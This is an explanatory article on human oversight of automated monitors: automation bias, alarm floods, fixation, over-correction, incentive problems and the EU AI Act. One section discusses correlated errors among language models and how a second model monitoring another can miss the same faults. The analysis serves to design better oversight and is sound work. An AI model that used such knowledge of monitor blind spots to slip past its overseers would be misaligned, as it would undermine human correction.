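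| Errors shared across copies | Partly shared, especially among people with the same training | Completely shared by identical copies of a fixed rule, and often shared by different language models |

Consistency makes a monitor easier to test, because engineers can feed it a wrong reading and see what it does, but they have to think of that reading first. A person can sometimes stop a harmful correction without having foreseen the fault, as the Lion Air crew did the evening before the crash.

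### Errors that copies share

Every 737 MAX had the same MCAS rule, so all of them were vulnerable to the same sensor fault. On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the Lion Air crash, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after an erroneous angle-of-attack reading. People with the same training can also make the same errors, as the operators at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse did, but no two people are exactly alike. One advantage of identical software is that a single update can correct every copy.

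Different language models can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. It was 0.78 on the 414 questions left after the researchers removed those whose answers might have leaked into the training data. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors.

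Averaging several forecasts is much less useful when their errors are correlated. If each forecaster's errors have a variance of V, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts has:

error variance = V × [r + (1 − r) ÷ n]

This gives 0.47V for three people with a correlation of 0.2, a reduction of more than half, but 0.85V for three models with a correlation of 0.77, a reduction of only 15%. Adding more models of the same kind could never bring the result below 0.77V.

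Part of the correlation may come from the questions. An event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecast wrong in the same direction, however different the forecasters are. This would affect people too, but the human figures come from other research, so 0.77 and 0.1 to 0.3 are only roughly comparable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids some of this difficulty by using multiple-choice questions and counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models. This could be because better models learn the same shortcuts, but there are other possible explanations. The paper points out that some wrong answers are closer to correct, and more accurate models may prefer those.

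Shared errors are a particular problem when one model monitors another. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time. This rises to 2.8% with a correlation of 0.2 and almost 8% with a correlation of 0.77, at which point the second monitor catches only about a fifth of what the first one misses. The 0.77 comes from forecasts and may not apply to fault detection. But if a developer adds a second model and assumes independence, the chance that both miss a fault could be several times higher than the developer expects.

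Shin's reviewer did far better than this calculation suggests, probably because the first model's omissions came from its instructions. The second model was given a different question, and both models could identify the dangerous findings when asked about them. A reviewer should help much less with a fault that both models miss because of their training.

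## What happens when a person relies on an automated monitor's alerts?

People who use an automated monitor tend to catch more of the faults it flags, but in some experiments they caught fewer of the faults it missed. Designers make alerts salient on purpose, so an alert can draw attention away from everything else, just as the flashing temperature reading does. In breast screening, for example, detection software typically places a salient visual cue over a suspicious part of the image, according to *The message matters*, an article on how such software affects cancer detection.

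### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, distinguished two ways of depending on a monitor. Compliance is acting on its alerts, and reliance is treating its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. If alarm software monitors a boiler, the overseer complies when she cuts the fuel because the alarm has sounded, and relies on the software when she leaves the gauges unread because the alarm is quiet. Too much compliance leads her to act on false alarms, and too much reliance leads her to miss problems the software fails to detect. The term "automation bias" covers both errors.

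Parasuraman and Manzey argued in a 2010 review that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. An overseer with several tasks moves her attention away from whatever a machine is monitoring, especially if the machine has been reliable. She may do this without consciously deciding to trust it. She may also glance at a gauge without taking in what it shows, as some of the radiologists looked at the gorilla without noticing it.

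*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) summarises wider research as finding that people tend to follow automated advice without adequately examining the data behind it, and that they are often more likely to follow wrong advice if the system is usually right. Skipping a slow check on a very reliable monitor can be a sensible choice rather than a failure of attention.

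### Missing the more important target

A correct alert can make people miss something else. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998), Yeh, Wickens and Seagull had 16 people, half of them Army personnel, search for military targets in hilly terrain shown on the walls around them. Each scene contained a tank, a soldier or a land mine. An arrow pointed towards every tank, half of the mines and none of the soldiers.

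One scene in ten also contained a nuclear device, which never had an arrow. The device stood out more than the other targets and was within 15 degrees of a tank or soldier, and the experimenters told people that reporting it took priority. People found it 72% of the time when it was near a soldier, but only 53% when it was near a tank with an arrow (p = 0.002).

The arrow was never wrong, and it led people towards the part of the scene that contained the device. But people could report only one object per scene, so anyone who reported the tank had no chance to notice the device afterwards. At work, an overseer can usually keep looking after dealing with an alert. The tanks and soldiers also looked different, which may explain part of the gap.

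The arrow's main benefit was speed. Mines were the only targets that appeared both with and without an arrow. People found them much faster with one, but not significantly more often.

Newer evidence for this effect is weaker. Warden's doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing visual search performance*, describes three experiments that used a desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and a moving virtual scene. Searchers clearly tended to follow wrong cues, but showed only "a trend" towards missing a more important target that had no cue.

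### Following a wrong cue

Warden and colleagues' 2023 experiment measured how often people follow a wrong cue. Fifty-six students wore augmented-reality headsets, which add computer images to the wearer's view. They studied a picture of a toy-block object for five seconds, then looked for the object among 48 similar ones. They did some searches without help and others with the headset showing an arrow pointing to the object, a small map marking its position, or a picture of it that stayed in view.

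For half the students, the cues were wrong in one search out of six, and the experimenters warned them that this could happen. In those searches, a lookalike had replaced the object, so the right answer was that the object was absent.

| Help | Right answers when the cue was correct | Right answers when the cue was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Picture | 80% | 43% |

Students answered correctly 65% of the time without help. They did about as badly with a wrong map as with a wrong arrow. The article gives 57% instead of 43% for the picture in one place, but its other figures are consistent with 43%. Each student saw only two wrong cues of each kind, so each percentage in the last column comes from 56 searches.

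The students took longer when the arrow was wrong, so they were not following it entirely blindly. Some people also trusted the cues too little. The experimenters truthfully told the other half of the students that their cues were always correct, but even with the best cue these students gave the right answer only 92% of the time.

Warden and colleagues conclude that the most effective cue also produced the most automation bias. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because students had to compare the lookalike the arrow pointed at with a picture they remembered, while the picture cue helped them spot the difference by continuing to show the real object. The 65% is also an average over all unaided searches, so it does not show how often students would have chosen the lookalike without any cue.

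Other evidence on whether more compelling cues are more dangerous is mixed. Warden and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Yeh and Wickens in which a headset arrow helped soldiers more than a handheld display did when it was right, and hurt their performance more when it was wrong. But in the earlier experiment by Yeh and colleagues, placing a marker directly over the cued target did not make people miss the nuclear device more often.

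Even with its mistakes, the arrow was worth having in the block search. It gave the right answer more often overall:

(5/6 × 89%) + (1/6 × 13%) = 76%

The same calculation gives 74% for the picture. The arrow was also about ten seconds faster than searching without help. If students had behaved the same way at other error rates, the picture would have been more accurate than the arrow when the cues were wrong more than 23% of the time, and searching without help would have been more accurate than the arrow above 32%. In practice these thresholds would probably be higher, because people depend less on a cue when they know it is less reliable.

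### Reading scans with AI

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) imitated cancer-detection software in a laboratory. People without medical training looked for a target hidden in visual noise while software marked 75% of the targets. The marks improved their performance overall, but people with the software missed more of the unmarked targets and looked at less of the image than people without it.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, in which three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes that supposedly came from an AI system, then read the same X-rays without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers placed the boxes to mark 80% of the lesions and wrongly mark 20% of the normal images, and they told the radiologists to expect this accuracy.

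The table shows the percentage of images each radiologist read correctly, first without boxes and then with them. It leaves out 12 images that had both a lesion without a box and a box in the wrong place.

| Images | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion with a correct box (96) | 70%, then 83% | 82%, then 99% | 64%, then 85% |
| Lesion with no box (12) | 58%, then 67% | 67%, then 17% | 42%, then 58% |
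| No lesion and no box (48) | 94%, then 73% | 65%, then 98% | 96%, then 88% |
| No lesion but a false box (12) | 100%, then 92% | 58%, then 17% | 100%, then 83% |

Radiologist 2 almost always reported a lesion when the simulated AI drew a box and no lesion when it didn't. This radiologist correctly read 81% of images with lesions and 82% of those without, up from 79% and 63% without the boxes. These rates were nearly the same as the simulated AI's. Accuracy on images with lesions rose slightly because the gains on marked lesions slightly outweighed the losses on unmarked ones.

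Radiologist 1 seems to have reacted the opposite way. When the AI's boxes were shown, this radiologist reported lesions in 13 of the 48 normal images that had no box, compared with 3 when reading without boxes. Knowing that the AI missed a fifth of lesions may have made this reader more suspicious of clear images. The study shows that radiologists can react very differently to the same monitor, but it had too few readers (three) and images (12 in some groups) to show which reaction is more common.

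The eye-tracking results also suggest that marks do not always narrow attention. On correctly marked images, the radiologists spent an average of 4.9 seconds longer and looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs when the boxes were shown than when they were not. But all three read the images with boxes first, so they may have been more careful because it was the start of the study. The researchers did not analyse eye movements on the images where the boxes were wrong or missing.

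A mammography study by Gommers and others, which Matsumoto and colleagues describe, found the opposite pattern. Readers with AI help looked longer at the lesions and covered less of the breast, and their accuracy improved. Looking at less of an image may do little harm if the AI's marks are usually in the right place.

### How much can weaker checking cost?

Suppose a monitor misses 20% of a boiler's faults, and the overseer would miss 30% of them if she scanned the gauges without it. She acts on every correct alert, so the two of them together miss only the faults that the monitor misses and she does not find herself:

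joint miss rate = monitor's miss rate × overseer's miss rate for unflagged faults

Suppose a monitor misses 20% of faults and the person overseeing it would miss 30% on her own. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of faults. But if she starts to rely on the monitor and misses 80% of the faults it does not flag, both miss 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. That is much better than the 30% she would miss alone, but only slightly better than the monitor's 20%. A manager who assumed independence would expect fewer than half as many missed faults as occur.

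Counting missed faults can also hide an increase in harm. Suppose the 80% of faults that the monitor flags are minor and cost 1 unit each if nobody catches them, while the other 20% are serious and cost 10 units each. The expected results for 100 faults are:

| | Minor faults missed | Serious faults missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 24 | 6 | 84 |
| Overseer relying on the monitor | 0 | 16 | 160 |

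The monitor nearly halves the number of missed faults but almost doubles their cost. In this example, it does more harm than good whenever a serious fault costs more than 2.4 times as much as a minor one. In the nuclear-device experiment, the cue similarly pointed to the less important target.

### Why false alarms lead people to ignore alerts

Most alerts can be false even if the monitor is fairly accurate, because the faults it looks for are often rare. Cancers, for example, typically appear in fewer than 1% of cases in screening, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases have a fault, and a monitor detects 80% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of the normal cases:

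| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Silence | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

Only 80 of the 575 alerts (14%) are real, so the overseer gets about six false alarms for every real one. When the monitor is silent, there is no problem 99.8% of the time. She therefore has good reason to trust its silence and to doubt any particular alert, and she may respond more slowly to each new alert or switch the sound off.

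According to Warden and colleagues, people trust and depend on automation less as it becomes less reliable, and they react more strongly to false alarms than to misses. This may be partly because false alarms are easier to notice. An overseer who checks a false alarm soon learns that nothing was wrong, but she may not find out about a missed fault for months, if ever.

Ignoring alerts because most of them are false can be a serious mistake. In this example, an alert raises the chance of a fault from 1% to 14%. If the overseer investigated a random 14% of alerts, to match the proportion that are real, she would find about 11 of the 80 flagged faults.

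Which cases an overseer should check depends on how much worse it is to miss a fault than to carry out a check. If a check always finds any fault that is present, checking alerts is worthwhile when a missed fault is more than about 7 times as bad as a check. Checking the silent cases as well is worthwhile only when a missed fault is more than about 470 times as bad. Between those ratios, the overseer should check every alert and leave the silent cases alone, even though six out of seven checks will find nothing.

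A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more faults. If it detected 60% of faults and raised a false alarm on 1% of normal cases, 38% of its alerts would be real, but it would miss 40 faults in 10,000 cases instead of 20. The overseer might still catch more faults with this monitor if she ignored fewer of its alerts.

### When too many alarms sound at once

Alarms can also make one another harder to notice when many go off at once, as at Three Mile Island. A light that would stand out if it flashed alone doesn't stand out among 100 others, so the operator can no longer use salience to decide where to look first.

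A standard model of visual search, which Warden and colleagues use for their block experiment, gives a rough idea of the delay. If a person checks similar items one at a time until she finds the right one, then:

average search time = fixed time + (number of other items × time per item) ÷ 2

If an operator takes three seconds to read and dismiss each alarm, she will take 15 seconds on average to reach one critical alarm among 10 others, and 150 seconds among 100 others. If new alarms arrive faster than one every three seconds, the backlog will keep growing. Real operators may do better by recognising patterns, or worse if they have to investigate each alarm.

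More accurate sensors would not necessarily prevent a flood of alarms, because all the alarms may be correct. One leak can set off alarms for pressure, temperature and water level without any of them indicating the leak itself. In other cases one faulty sensor sets off several alarms, as on Lion Air Flight 610.

### Why careful checking can cost more as failures become rarer

Making an automated monitor more reliable can also cause problems. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that the pay needed to keep people checking an AI system rises sharply as its errors become rarer. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises their argument.

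An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose careful checking for a whole shift catches any serious error the AI makes, but takes effort that an overseer values at $20. Her employer can see whether an error got through, but not whether she checked. It pays her a bonus at the end of each shift in which no error got through, and it cannot fine her when one does.

If the chance of an error is p, an overseer who does not check still gets the bonus with a probability of 1 − p. Checking raises her expected bonus by p × bonus, so it is worth her effort only if:

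bonus ≥ $20 ÷ p

If an uncaught error costs the employer $100,000, the figures per shift are:

| Chance of an error | Bonus needed | Average loss prevented by checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100 | $20,000 |
| 2% | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.2% | $10,000 | $200 |

In the last row, checking would take $20 of effort and prevent an average loss of $200, so it is still worthwhile in itself. But the employer would have to pay $10,000 to be sure of the checking, and would do better to accept the occasional failure. According to the Wharton summary, organisations in this position might also limit their use of AI or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

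The result depends on what the employer can observe. If it could instead pay $10,000 for each error the overseer catches, it would pay this on average once in 500 shifts, or $20 a shift. Bastani and Cachon's argument also applies mainly to unpredictable failures. If all the errors in the last row happened in a recognisable tenth of the shifts, the chance of an error in those shifts would be 2%. The employer could then pay a $1,000 bonus for only those shifts, an average of $100 across all shifts.

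This is a model of what it would take to motivate a self-interested overseer, not an observation of how overseers behave. Some overseers may check carefully out of professional pride. The Wharton summary says professional norms are not enough when AI rarely fails, but it gives no data on this.

Experiments show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and *The message matters* cites research that found the same effect among specialists reading mammograms in a clinic. This fits the model's prediction that checking gets worse as errors become rarer, but effort and pay may not be the reason. If people miss rare faults because they have stopped expecting them, a larger bonus might make them look longer without making them much better at noticing faults.

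Higher pay would also do little for an overseer who has lost the skill to recognise an error. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, argues that people keep this skill by doing the work themselves, and that AI systems take this practice away. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out. This is plausible, but the article cites no study that measured such a decline in people who oversee AI.

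## What reduces fixation and over-correction?

In small experiments, interrupting the display that held people's attention helped them notice something else, and in practice a newcomer's fresh view sometimes breaks a fixation. Much of the other advice on fixation is based more on plausible reasoning than on tests. Support for the over-correction remedies comes mostly from arithmetic, which also shows that each remedy can delay the response to a real fault.

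### Breaking a fixation

#### A person with a fresh view

It usually takes someone with a fresh point of view to break a fixation, according to Woods and colleagues, who cite 1987 research by Woods and others in nuclear power. A newcomer has not already explained away the contrary evidence. One example is the third pilot in the Lion Air cockpit, who told the crew that the aircraft was diving.

When a fixation ends, it is usually because a newcomer broke it, but this finding doesn't show how often newcomers succeed. If crews almost never broke their own fixations, newcomers could break only one in five and still account for most of those that end. George Kunder, for example, arrived at Three Mile Island 45 minutes into the accident and was as puzzled as the operators.

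Teams can try to arrange for a fresh view instead of waiting for a visitor to bring one. Woods and colleagues mention adding someone with a different background, having some members form their views separately, and assigning a critic to challenge the others' assessment. They say these techniques may work in principle but give no results for them. Assigning a critic takes little effort, but colleagues may discount objections from someone whose job is to object.

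The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, also describes separate assessment in its guide *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a sequential "four-eyes" check, a second person reviews the first person's decision. In a parallel check, each person decides without knowing the other's answer. The parallel check seems to protect better against fixation, because a colleague's wrong suggestion can mislead a reviewer, as it did the hospital residents described earlier.

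The benefit of a second overseer also depends on whether either person can intervene alone or both must agree. The first rule reduces neglect but increases over-correction, and the second does the reverse. Suppose each person misses 20% of faults and intervenes needlessly in 5% of normal cases, and their errors are independent. If either can intervene alone, the pair misses only 4% of faults but intervenes needlessly in almost 10% of normal cases. If both must agree, the pair intervenes needlessly in only 0.25% of normal cases but misses 36% of faults.

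#### Why another alarm may not help

Van der Vlugt and Wieringa argued that existing remedies try to prevent fixation and do little once it has started (*Is Overcoming of Fixation Possible?*, a short paper in Johnson, 2002, *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control*). Alarms show an operator the state of the system, not her own fixation. De Keyser and Woods had also observed fixated operators rejecting advice.

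Van der Vlugt and Wieringa proposed starting from the operator's point of view. In their account, her behaviour makes sense to her, and she cannot change it because she does not realise what effect it is having. This suggests telling her "the water level has fallen since you cut the feed" instead of "check the water level". They had no experiment to support the idea, which they took from a theory of human relationships. That theory's methods work over days or years, but control room operators may have only minutes.

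#### Removing the display

In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) tried briefly removing whatever the operator was concentrating on. *The perseveration syndrome in the pilot's activity* describes Airbus's Ghost project, which explored similar countermeasures for pilots who persist with a dangerous goal.

The 23 participants worked at French defence and aerospace institutes. They controlled a robot that, like the one in the experiment described earlier, headed back to base when its battery ran low. For 11 of them, the video they were using to examine the target disappeared for one second when the battery failed. An explanation of the robot's behaviour then took its place for three seconds and stayed on top of the restored video for three more. The other 12 got only the ordinary warnings, such as an orange battery icon.

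All 11 people in the first group noticed the failure, and 10 let the robot go home, as their instructions required. The other knowingly carried on, believing enough power remained. Of the 12 people with ordinary warnings, 8 carried on and later said they had noticed none of the changes on the screen. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.009).

The experiment doesn't show that removing the video caused the improvement. The explanation appeared where people were looking, and the robot stopped while it was on the screen, so a message on top of the video might have worked just as well. The interruption also came at the moment of the failure, before anyone could have persisted in a mistake for long, so it was closer to preventing a fixation than to breaking one. Finally, the software had identified the fault. A monitor that hasn't can still blank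 the screen, but it can't explain what went wrong.

Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020), in *Red Alert*, tested a milder interruption on 22 experienced air traffic controllers. Each controller handled two demanding 15-minute scenarios, each with six collision alerts. In one, every alert came with a faint orange-red flash over the whole screen for 0.3 seconds. Controllers detected 69% of alerts with the flash and 58% without it, a gain of about 0.7 alerts per scenario. Their average response time fell from 9.7 seconds to 6.4, and they guided aircraft about equally well in both scenarios.

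The researchers had not told the controllers about the flash. Half worked out what it was for, and they detected 92% of alerts with it. The other half detected 47%, and the flash made no clear difference for them. Some of them took it for a software fault or a deliberate attempt to stress them. Saint-Lot and colleagues conclude that controllers need training to use the flash. This is sensible, but understanding the flash may not have caused all of the difference between the groups, because controllers who spotted more alerts also had more chances to see that the flash came with them.

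Stronger interruptions can do more harm. According to Saint-Lot and colleagues, an earlier design that removed information sped up people's responses to alarms but slowed their return to their main task. An overseer might accept that delay for a rare emergency, but not for every alert.

### Preventing attention from narrowing

#### Displays that show relations

Poor feedback about whether a system is meeting its goals often contributes to fixation, according to Woods and colleagues, and designers in nuclear power tried new kinds of display after Three Mile Island. The operators there had to compare pressure and temperature themselves to work out that the water was boiling. A display could do this for them:

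margin to boiling = boiling point at the current pressure − current temperature

Suppose the water is at 580°F. At 2,150 pounds per square inch it boils at about 646°F, so the margin is about 66 degrees. If the pressure falls to 1,300 pounds per square inch, the boiling point falls to about 577°F and the water starts to boil, although the thermometer reading has not changed.

A combined number is wrong if either sensor is wrong, and people can fixate on it too. The highway-in-the-sky display also shows pilots a goal and their position relative to it, and its effect on whether pilots noticed other events was mixed in the simulator studies described earlier.

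#### Scan training and gaze-based prompts

Scan training teaches people to check their instruments in a regular pattern. If the boiler overseer spends two seconds on each of five dials in turn, she leaves each one unwatched for eight seconds at a time. This limits how long she neglects any dial, but it is too slow if the water can run low in three seconds, and it wastes time on dials that hardly change.

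Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe a 1997 study in which more experienced pilots also looked at instruments related to the main one they were using. This may be a good habit to teach, but the study compared pilots with different levels of experience, so it does not show that teaching it to novices would make them as good as experienced pilots.

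Software can also track a person's eyes and prompt her when she has not looked at something important. The drone-operator study left it unclear whether such prompts help, and looking at an instrument does not guarantee understanding it. Mumaw and Billman describe a Boeing 747 simulator experiment in which the autopilot was in a mode that would prevent the aircraft from descending when planned. Only 4 of 20 pilots corrected the mode in time. Of the other 16, 9 had looked at the mode display and done nothing. A prompt to look would not have appeared for those nine, so it could have helped seven pilots at most.

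Gaze-based prompts can also be unnecessary, because people notice some changes out of the corner of their eye. Asking the overseer for the reading would better test whether she knows it. Mumaw and Billman mention measuring awareness by briefly hiding the display and asking for a current value. This interrupts the work, though, and even a pilot who can name the autopilot's mode may not know what the autopilot will do.

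#### Practice with faults

People can also practise on planted faults. In airport security, software inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images of bags at unpredictable intervals, then tells the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends similar "awareness checkpoints" for people who oversee automated decisions. Making targets less rare may counter people's tendency to stop expecting them.

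Planted faults also let a manager measure how often overseers miss faults. If they miss 20 out of 200, the true miss rate for faults of that kind is probably between 7% and 15%. But designers can only plant faults they have thought of, so overseers may get better at catching familiar faults without getting better at noticing unexpected ones.

In Johnson's proceedings, Naikar and Saunders suggest letting trainees experience the consequences of their errors. For example, a flying instructor might enter the wrong weapons setting and leave it uncorrected, so that the pilot learns to recognise the signs and recover. They call the first applications "encouraging", which is weaker evidence than a comparison with ordinary training would be. The EDPS cites process-control research in which exposing trainees to an aid's failures reduced automation bias. This supports training people on a monitor's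 mistakes, although automation bias is only one cause of fixation.

### Limiting over-correction

#### Control charts

A control chart plots each reading against limits that ordinary noise rarely crosses, usually three standard deviations either side of the average. Suppose a boiler's temperature averages 200°C in normal running, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The overseer doesn't adjust the fuel while readings stay between 194 and 206, and looks for a cause when one falls outside that range.

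If the readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% of them will fall outside by chance. With one reading a minute, that means a false alarm about every six hours. If she keeps similar charts for five independent indicators, she will get one about every 75 minutes. Narrower limits catch real changes sooner but raise more false alarms:

| Real change in the average temperature | Average readings until an alarm, limits at 2 standard deviations | Average readings until an alarm, limits at 3 standard deviations |
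|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 370 |
| 2 degrees | 6 | 44 |
| 4 degrees | 2 | 6 |
| 6 degrees | 1.2 | 2 |

With the wider limits, a lasting rise of 2 degrees would go unnoticed for an average of 44 minutes. That delay may be fine for a slow drift in fuel efficiency, but not for a fault that could wreck the boiler in ten minutes.

The 0.27% figure can also be badly wrong when consecutive readings are correlated, because people often estimate the standard deviation from the differences between them. If the correlation is 0.8, that estimate will be less than half the true value, and about 18% of normal readings will fall outside the supposed three-sigma limits. An overseer who reacted to all of them would again be over-correcting for noise.

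#### Smaller corrections and waiting periods

A control chart helps an overseer decide whether to act, but not how much to correct. By the variance formula given earlier, a small gain (K) does little harm to a process that needs no correction. But small corrections take longer to remove a real error:

share of the error left after n corrections = (1 − K)ⁿ

With a gain of 0.2, removing at least 90% of a lasting error takes 11 corrections. A gain of 0.5 takes four, and a gain of 1 takes one. An overseer could use a small gain for readings inside the control limits and a large one for those outside, but then a wild reading from a broken sensor would trigger the largest correction.

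An overseer who waits for a correction to take effect avoids correcting the same error twice. If she acts sooner, she may still correct it twice, and waiting longer than necessary only delays her reaction to whatever happens next.

Even a wait of the right length can delay the operator's response to a new fault. If the boiler takes four minutes to respond and a new fault starts ten seconds after she acts, she will ignore it for almost four minutes. She can reduce this risk by watching the other gauges and cutting the wait short if one shows a new problem. Waiting also doesn't protect her from a faulty reading. MCAS paused for five seconds before repeating a command, but the sensor was just as wrong after each pause.

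#### Rules written in advance

An overseer can decide in advance what would justify an intervention and how large it should be. Gaube and colleagues recommend clear guidelines on whether and when to intervene. Such guidelines make the response depend less on which signal stands out at the time, but they can also preserve a mistake, as at Three Mile Island, where the written procedure required operators to control the water level that misled them.

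A rule can at least require more evidence for actions that people cannot undo. Woods and colleagues give an example from Apollo 13, after an explosion damaged the spacecraft. The flight director, Glynn Lunney, was reluctant to close a fuel-cell valve because two thirds of the main craft's power supply would then stay shut off even if the oxygen pressure recovered. He kept questioning the controller responsible, who checked with his own team again before Lunney agreed. Lunney later called this "stalling". He had no way of knowing that the explosion had already closed the valve.

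Asking for confirmation makes sense when an action can't be undone and a short delay is safe. If a boiler's water is nearly gone, a rule that requires three people to agree before anyone cuts the fuel could be worse than no rule.

### Adding sensors, monitors and reviews

A second sensor can expose a fault in the first, but their disagreement does not show which one is wrong. The automation can switch itself off, losing its benefit, or the designers can add a third sensor and go with the majority. Either way, the sensors must not share a likely cause of failure, as most of the position checks on the Royal Majesty did.

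The same reasoning applies to software monitors. If one boiler monitor relies mainly on temperature, a second could use pressure, water level and fuel flow, but not temperature. The second monitor would probably be less accurate alone, but a broken thermometer could not affect it. With language models, the question matters as well as the input. In Shin's small test, an open-ended second review recovered every omitted finding, but it also raised some false alerts.

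#### Checking the cases nobody flagged

An overseer who reviews only a monitor's alerts never learns what the monitor missed. When there are too many decisions to check them all, the EDPS suggests reviewing a sample, and checking more of them where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that any harm may already have happened by the time of the review, and that errors outside the sample stay hidden.

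The sample of silent cases may need to be larger than an overseer would expect. In the earlier example, a monitor was silent on 9,425 of 10,000 cases, 20 of which had faults it missed. A random check of 500 silent cases would find about one fault on average, and would find none about a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the overseer would need to check about 1,300 silent cases, even if she recognised every fault she saw.

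A clean audit can be misleading. Finding no faults in 500 cases that the monitor didn't flag would still leave room for about 56 missed faults among all the unflagged cases. The monitor had caught 80, so it could be missing about 40% of faults. Sampling more of the cases the monitor was unsure about would help, but if it is confident in its mistakes, this sampling will tend to skip them. Some of the sample should therefore be random.

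### What does the EU AI Act require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Because both must agree, this check should reduce wrongful action but increase missed matches.

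These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

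#### Does it cover fixation on a true signal?

The article says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. This wording most naturally describes somebody who follows wrong advice. Suppose instead that an AI system correctly reports that a boiler is too hot, and the overseer works on the temperature while the water runs low. She was right to believe the report. It would stretch the wording to say that she over-relied on the report by treating it as a full account of the boiler's condition.

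The clause on automation bias does not seem to apply if the signal she fixates on comes from an ordinary gauge or from users' complaints, because that signal is not the AI system's output. The broader requirement to watch for anomalies might apply if she neglects a fault in the AI system itself. The article also requires that people be able to override or stop a system, but it sets no limit on how strongly they should intervene, so it does little to reduce over-correction.

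Awareness of a bias may also not be enough to prevent it. The students in Warden and colleagues' block search usually gave the wrong answer when the arrow was wrong, although they knew this could happen. Gaube and colleagues add that regulators will struggle to test whether oversight complies with the law, because the criteria are hard to make measurable.

### How well does the advice to organisations hold up?

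Gaube and colleagues offer organisations a template for planning oversight, which covers the signals overseers receive, how they interpret them, who may intervene and under what rules. They say good monitoring requires the right information to be available and overseers to detect it and interpret it correctly. Separating these requirements helps locate a failure. Moving the water gauge next to the thermometer helps an overseer who never looks at the gauge, but not one who sees a low level and assumes the gauge is faulty.

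The researchers applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and might each leave the job to the other. This suggests the template can expose gaps in a plan, but the researchers did not test whether using it reduces errors or harm.

The EDPS recommends that organisations give overseers enough time, training and authority to disagree with a system. For tasks that are not urgent, it suggests that overseers record their own judgement before seeing the system's. This should keep the system's answer from shaping their first impression, but they have to do the whole task by hand, which loses much of the time the system was meant to save.

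The advice to make systems explain their decisions has had mixed results in tests. The EDPS cites one study in which explanations reduced over-reliance and another in which they increased it. An explanation can itself be a salient and misleading signal. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple, limited explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate.

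Comparing people's decisions with the system's is also less informative than it looks. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. This could mean they accepted it uncritically or that it was usually right. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to know what officers did when the tool was wrong.

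The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Better displays and extra reviewers would probably not have changed that, because the problem was partly the professionals' goals.
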